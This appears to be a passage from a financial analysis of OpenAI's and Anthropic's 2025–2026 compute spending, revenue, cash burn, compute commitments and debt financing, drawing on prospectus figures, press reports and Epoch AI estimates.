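OpenAI would have needed a far larger shift to break even in 2025, when it spent roughly $8.5 billion on development compute and had an operating loss of $20.92 billion. It earned about $2.90 in revenue for each dollar it spent on inference for paying users. At that rate, it would have had to move $7.2 billion, about 85% of its development compute spending, to inference for paying users, and sell 2.6 times as much as it did at the same prices.

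Critics reply that a lab that moved chips from development to serving customers would soon lose those customers. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* includes the objection that open-source developers would catch up and offer the same capabilities for much less. GPT-5's history supports the critics, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three months. Sacra notes that many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models come out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems.

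This reply is strong against a cut as large as the one OpenAI would have needed, but much weaker against a 3% shift, which would hardly slow Anthropic's research. It also depends on competitors continuing to spend. If all the labs slowed down, each model could earn money for longer.

### The claim in 2026

Amodei's example compares one year's development cost with the next year's income. The table makes the same comparison for both labs, in billions of dollars, using gross profit instead of revenue. Only OpenAI's research and development totals come directly from audited accounts. OpenAI's 2026 figure assumes revenue of $32 billion to $35 billion and a gross margin of 39% all year.

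| Lab | Year of development | Development compute | All research and development | Gross profit the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5 | 7.8 | 4.3–5.6 |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 8.3–10.6 | 19.2 | 13–14 |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Below 2.4 | Unknown | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 2025 | About 4.6 | Below 12.6 | At least 14.4 in nine months |

OpenAI's income from running models pays for developing them only if development means compute alone. Its gross profit in 2025 roughly matched its spending on development compute in 2024, and its gross profit in 2026 should exceed its 2025 spending. Gross profit does not cover the full cost of research and development, which includes researchers' pay, in either year. Comparing profit with the previous year's spending is also a more generous test than Epoch AI's, because it gives revenue a full year to grow after the lab spends the money.

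Rising development costs don't fully explain OpenAI's losses either. If OpenAI had kept research and development spending at the 2025 level, its gross profit in 2026 would still fall more than $5 billion short of covering that spending, before marketing and administration. Its adjusted operating loss grew even as sales rose, from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Revenue rose by $3.3 billion between those quarters, so adjusted costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion.

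Anthropic's 2025 models paid for themselves. In the first nine months of 2026, the company had $14.4 billion left after paying for all its compute, including the compute used to develop new models. That is more than its operating expenses for all of 2025, which were about $12.6 billion. Its operating loss for those nine months was only $1.26 billion.

This result is mainly due to Anthropic's sales growth. Its revenue in those nine months was more than seven times its revenue for all of 2025. If revenue had only doubled in 2026, to $9.2 billion, a 50% gross margin would have produced $4.6 billion, just enough to cover the development compute of 2025, with nothing left for researchers' pay.

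## Can the labs keep paying for more compute?

If a lab's compute expense grows by a factor of c in a year and its revenue by a factor of r, its compute-to-revenue ratio changes by a factor of c/r. If both triple, the ratio stays the same, but investors and lenders have to supply three times as much money. The table shows this for a lab that starts with $35 billion of revenue and a ratio of 1.4, roughly OpenAI's position in 2026, and then triples its compute expense every year. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

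| Case | Revenue | Compute expense | Ratio | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 35 | 49 | 1.4 | 14 |
| Revenue triples, year 1 | 105 | 147 | 1.4 | 42 |
| Revenue triples, year 2 | 315 | 441 | 1.4 | 126 |
| Revenue doubles, year 1 | 70 | 147 | 2.1 | 77 |
| Revenue doubles, year 2 | 140 | 441 | 3.15 | 301 |

Over the two years, the lab needs $168 billion in outside funding if revenue triples annually and $378 billion if it doubles, not counting staff and other costs. To close the gap within a year while tripling compute spending, it would have to multiply its revenue by 4.2. If revenue only doubled, it could do so by holding growth in compute spending to 43%. But a lab can't always slow down that much, because it may have agreed to pay for capacity years ahead.

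### Anthropic's commitments

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic raised its reported compute commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The yearly averages below use the newer figures.

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
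| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $80 billion at the end of October. The first year's commitments equal 88% of that. Expenses other than compute ran at about $23 billion a year in the third quarter, excluding the donation charges. Anthropic would need about $93 billion of revenue to cover the commitments and these expenses, 17% more than the October figure. That looks manageable, because its annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (*OpenAI被困在增长里*, 2026).

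The years from late 2027 to 2030 are harder to fund. At the third quarter's ratio of 0.58, commitments of $117 billion a year would require about $200 billion of annual revenue, 2.5 times the October pace. Anthropic will probably sign more contracts too, but it may be able to avoid some of the payments it has already committed to. Of its total commitments, $213.8 billion depends on conditions or carries termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). For example, either side could leave the SpaceX contract disclosed in May 2026 on 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Such clauses also let a supplier take its capacity elsewhere.

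Anthropic's customers have committed to pay much less than Anthropic owes for compute. Its contracted future revenue was $13.8 billion at the end of September, about two months of sales at the October pace and a fifth of the compute payments due within a year. Many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, while Anthropic owes much of its compute bill whether or not it uses the capacity. If its third-quarter revenue had been 25% lower with the same costs, its operating loss would have been $4.8 billion instead of $0.6 billion. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so losing a few of them could cause a good part of such a drop. Anthropic has been offering businesses discounts in return for multi-year contracts with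 minimum spending.

Anthropic also has a large reserve. In September it had $146.6 billion of liquidity, made up of $95.6 billion in cash, $36.3 billion in short-term investments and $14.8 billion of available credit. This would cover about two years of compute payments at the first year's rate. Anthropic then raised more than $100 billion in its November stock market listing, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

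Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute. In December 2025 he said that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak. He said this before Anthropic signed several of its largest contracts. Buying too little is also risky. When Anthropic ran short of capacity and limited use at peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

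### OpenAI's forecasts

OpenAI has compute agreements worth about $750 billion through 2030, according to *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (Yang, 2026). That is 15 times its annualised revenue of about $50 billion. Anthropic's commitments through 2030 are less than six times its annualised revenue. OpenAI's total probably includes money it has already spent in 2026, but even without the $50 billion planned for that year, the total is 14 times revenue.

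OpenAI's forecasts of its total spending have also risen. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and a presentation in July showed $856 billion. The July figure also covers infrastructure, so the two may not be comparable, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

The next table gives OpenAI's successive forecasts of cash burn in billions of dollars. The yearly figures through early 2026 come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the five-year totals are calculated from them. Stan gives the totals for May and July, which use free cash flow and may follow a slightly different definition.

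| Date of forecast | Burn in 2026 | Burn in 2027 | Total for 2026–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 | 20 | 14 generated |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 17 | 35 | 69 burned |
| Early 2026 | 25 | 57 | 179 burned |
| May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 305 burned |
| July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 278 burned |
| December 2026 | 45 | 40 | Unknown |

In less than a year and a half, OpenAI went from expecting to generate cash over these five years to expecting to burn more than $250 billion. The July total was better than May's but still $99 billion worse than the forecast from early in the year. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) first reported the jump in the 2026 figure. OpenAI cut its forecast for 2027 at the same time, so the expected burn for the two years combined rose only from $82 billion in the early 2026 forecast to $85 billion.

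OpenAI's forecast that it will burn less cash in 2027 depends on revenue tripling, which it expects, from $35 billion to $105 billion. Its total spending, measured roughly as revenue plus cash burn, would grow only 1.8-fold, from $80 billion in 2026 to $145 billion in 2027. If revenue only doubled and OpenAI still spent $145 billion, it would burn about $75 billion. The actual burn would be somewhat lower, since fewer sales would also mean less inference.

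*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its internal target. Forlini points to GPT-6.2's poor reception and to competition from Google, Amazon and especially Anthropic. At this pace, OpenAI can still earn about $35 billion in 2026. But to earn $105 billion in 2027, it would have to raise its annualised revenue from $50 billion to about $190 billion by the end of that year, assuming steady percentage growth.

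OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so the full-year forecast implies that it will burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the remaining three quarters. It is not about to run out of money. A source told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last about three years at the burn rate forecast for 2027, or less than two if revenue only doubled.

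Raising more money has become difficult. In September, OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then later reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. Huxiu reports that OpenAI had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November and gave investors more time. OpenAI also lacks a credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

### Who pays for the gap

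Shareholders have supplied most of the cash. At Anthropic, most of their money has gone into a reserve. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, despite the operating loss, which included large non-cash charges. OpenAI has had to use shareholders' money to cover continuing losses.

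Some of those shareholders are also suppliers. In April 2026, Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. Of the new money, $5 billion was upfront and the rest was tied to milestones. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors) notes that Amazon's accounts show a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. Google is also an investor, and Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on its cloud.

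Lenders pay for much of the equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI expects to have capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, the added capacity would cost about $380 billion, but a lab that rents can leave much of this to its suppliers and their lenders. Stan says this is why OpenAI's forecast cash burn could fall between May and July even though its planned compute spending was higher than in February.

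Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, so they were relying on growth that had not yet happened.

About $34.5 billion of the debt pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for this purpose borrows the money in three layers, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Anthropic's lease payments repay them. Broadcom, which profits from the sale of TPU systems, has promised to cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying.

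| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |

After a default, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the equipment sold, and would then cover any remaining loss on A1 and A2, up to a reported $29 billion. The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, partly because they lack Broadcom's support and partly because they are repaid last. On the $24 billion A2 layer, that difference would cost $660 million a year, so Broadcom's support could be saving at most that much there.

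Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents them and supplies the capacity to Anthropic, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Even so, the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, carries 7.75% interest. Epoch AI suspects that the lenders charge this much because construction may be delayed and Google's support is limited.

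Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Its evidence is strong for Anthropic, but only about 9% of the debt in the first deal, the $4.5 billion B layer, had no support from a larger technology company. Guarantees on this scale may be hard to repeat. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for frontier labs through 2028. At the first deal's cost per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts could require up to $690 billion of debt, and Broadcom would have to support about $600 billion of it to match its share of the first deal. Forkast reported that a further $36 billion deal for Anthropic was at a preliminary stage.

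Repaying $34.5 billion in debt over five years at an average of 6% interest takes about $8.2 billion a year, which Anthropic has to earn from customers or raise elsewhere.

Events since August have been less encouraging for OpenAI and its suppliers. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for an Ohio data centre project that OpenAI will use, and the rating agency S&P put Nvidia's credit rating on negative watch in November. Oracle has borrowed heavily to fulfil its contract with OpenAI, worth about $300 billion, and the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default reached a record on 4 December. Huxiu also reports that a $500 billion infrastructure financing programme, which Nvidia and six financial firms announced in August, had invested nothing by 19 November.

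### Why fourfold growth cannot last

The cloud companies also have limits on what they can spend. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use savings to keep building at the same rate.

So far, frontier labs have grown faster than their suppliers by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. If the two labs quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% in five.

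After that, the labs' computing power can grow only as fast as the world's total. The large cloud companies have been raising capital spending by about 70% a year, which is enough to roughly triple computing power each year because chips keep improving. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling it each year would require capital spending to more than double annually. If capital spending is perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even doubling it every year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, almost 8% of the world's current economic output. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

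Progress could continue even if spending grew more slowly. If capital spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would still grow for years, and labs could train better models with the computing power they had.

### Does revenue follow compute?

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that a lab that buys more computing capacity will earn more revenue. OpenAI's figures for 2025 fit this well, as its data centre capacity and revenue both more than tripled. In December 2026 Friar described a loop in which OpenAI invests in AI to earn revenue, then uses that revenue to develop AI further.

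That loop is also a reason to doubt that the correlation shows more compute causing higher revenue. A lab with fast-growing sales can raise more money and buy more compute, so the revenue growth could be causing the compute growth. A successful model could also increase both. Nearly everything at OpenAI grew quickly in these years, so a few annual figures can't show which explanation is right.

Compute limits revenue when customers want more than a lab can supply, as with Anthropic's usage limits in 2026. Anthropic's willingness to pay extra for short-term capacity suggests that it expected to sell the output. But additional compute doesn't create demand by itself. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic more than doubled its revenue with only 15% more compute expense. OpenAI's spending grew faster in the second half of the year, yet its annualised revenue stalled in October and November.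 Friar could fairly reply that two months is too short a test, because development compute brings in revenue only when a new model is released. However, the release of a new model, GPT-6.2, in mid-November did not restart growth.

### The critics' case

Critics such as Ed Zitron, the writer who published OpenAI's leaked accounts, doubt that the labs' revenue is as solid as it looks, partly because of how it is reported. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, writes that OpenAI has used annualised revenue to justify its spending, which has annoyed investors who want a clearer picture. This measure can greatly overstate a year's revenue. OpenAI's figure of $3 billion for its advertising business came from scaling up a single day's sales, on Cyber Monday, one of the busiest days for online shopping in the United States.

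The objection is weaker for OpenAI as a whole. The company expects to book almost $13 billion of revenue in the fourth quarter, which would confirm its annualised figure of about $50 billion. The objection hardly applies to Anthropic, which reports recognised revenue in its prospectus.

Critics also call deals like Amazon's circular, because the supplier gives the lab money that the lab then spends with the supplier. Amazon's $33 billion of past and promised investment could pay for at most a third of the more than $100 billion that Anthropic has agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so the deal can't be entirely circular. But it does concentrate risk. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose a large customer and much of its investment at the same time, and Broadcom would lose chip orders just as lenders called on its guarantee.

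Falling prices are a more direct threat to the ratio. Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Huxiu. A lab that halves its prices has to sell twice as much to earn the same revenue, which doubles its inference cost unless its models become cheaper to run. Long contracts can make this worse by fixing what the lab pays for capacity while the price of its product falls.

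So far, Anthropic's sales growth has more than made up for its price cuts. The cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million in the third quarter of 2026, but higher usage and other sales growth added about $6 billion, so revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Without the cuts, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, assuming customers would have used Claude just as much at the higher prices.
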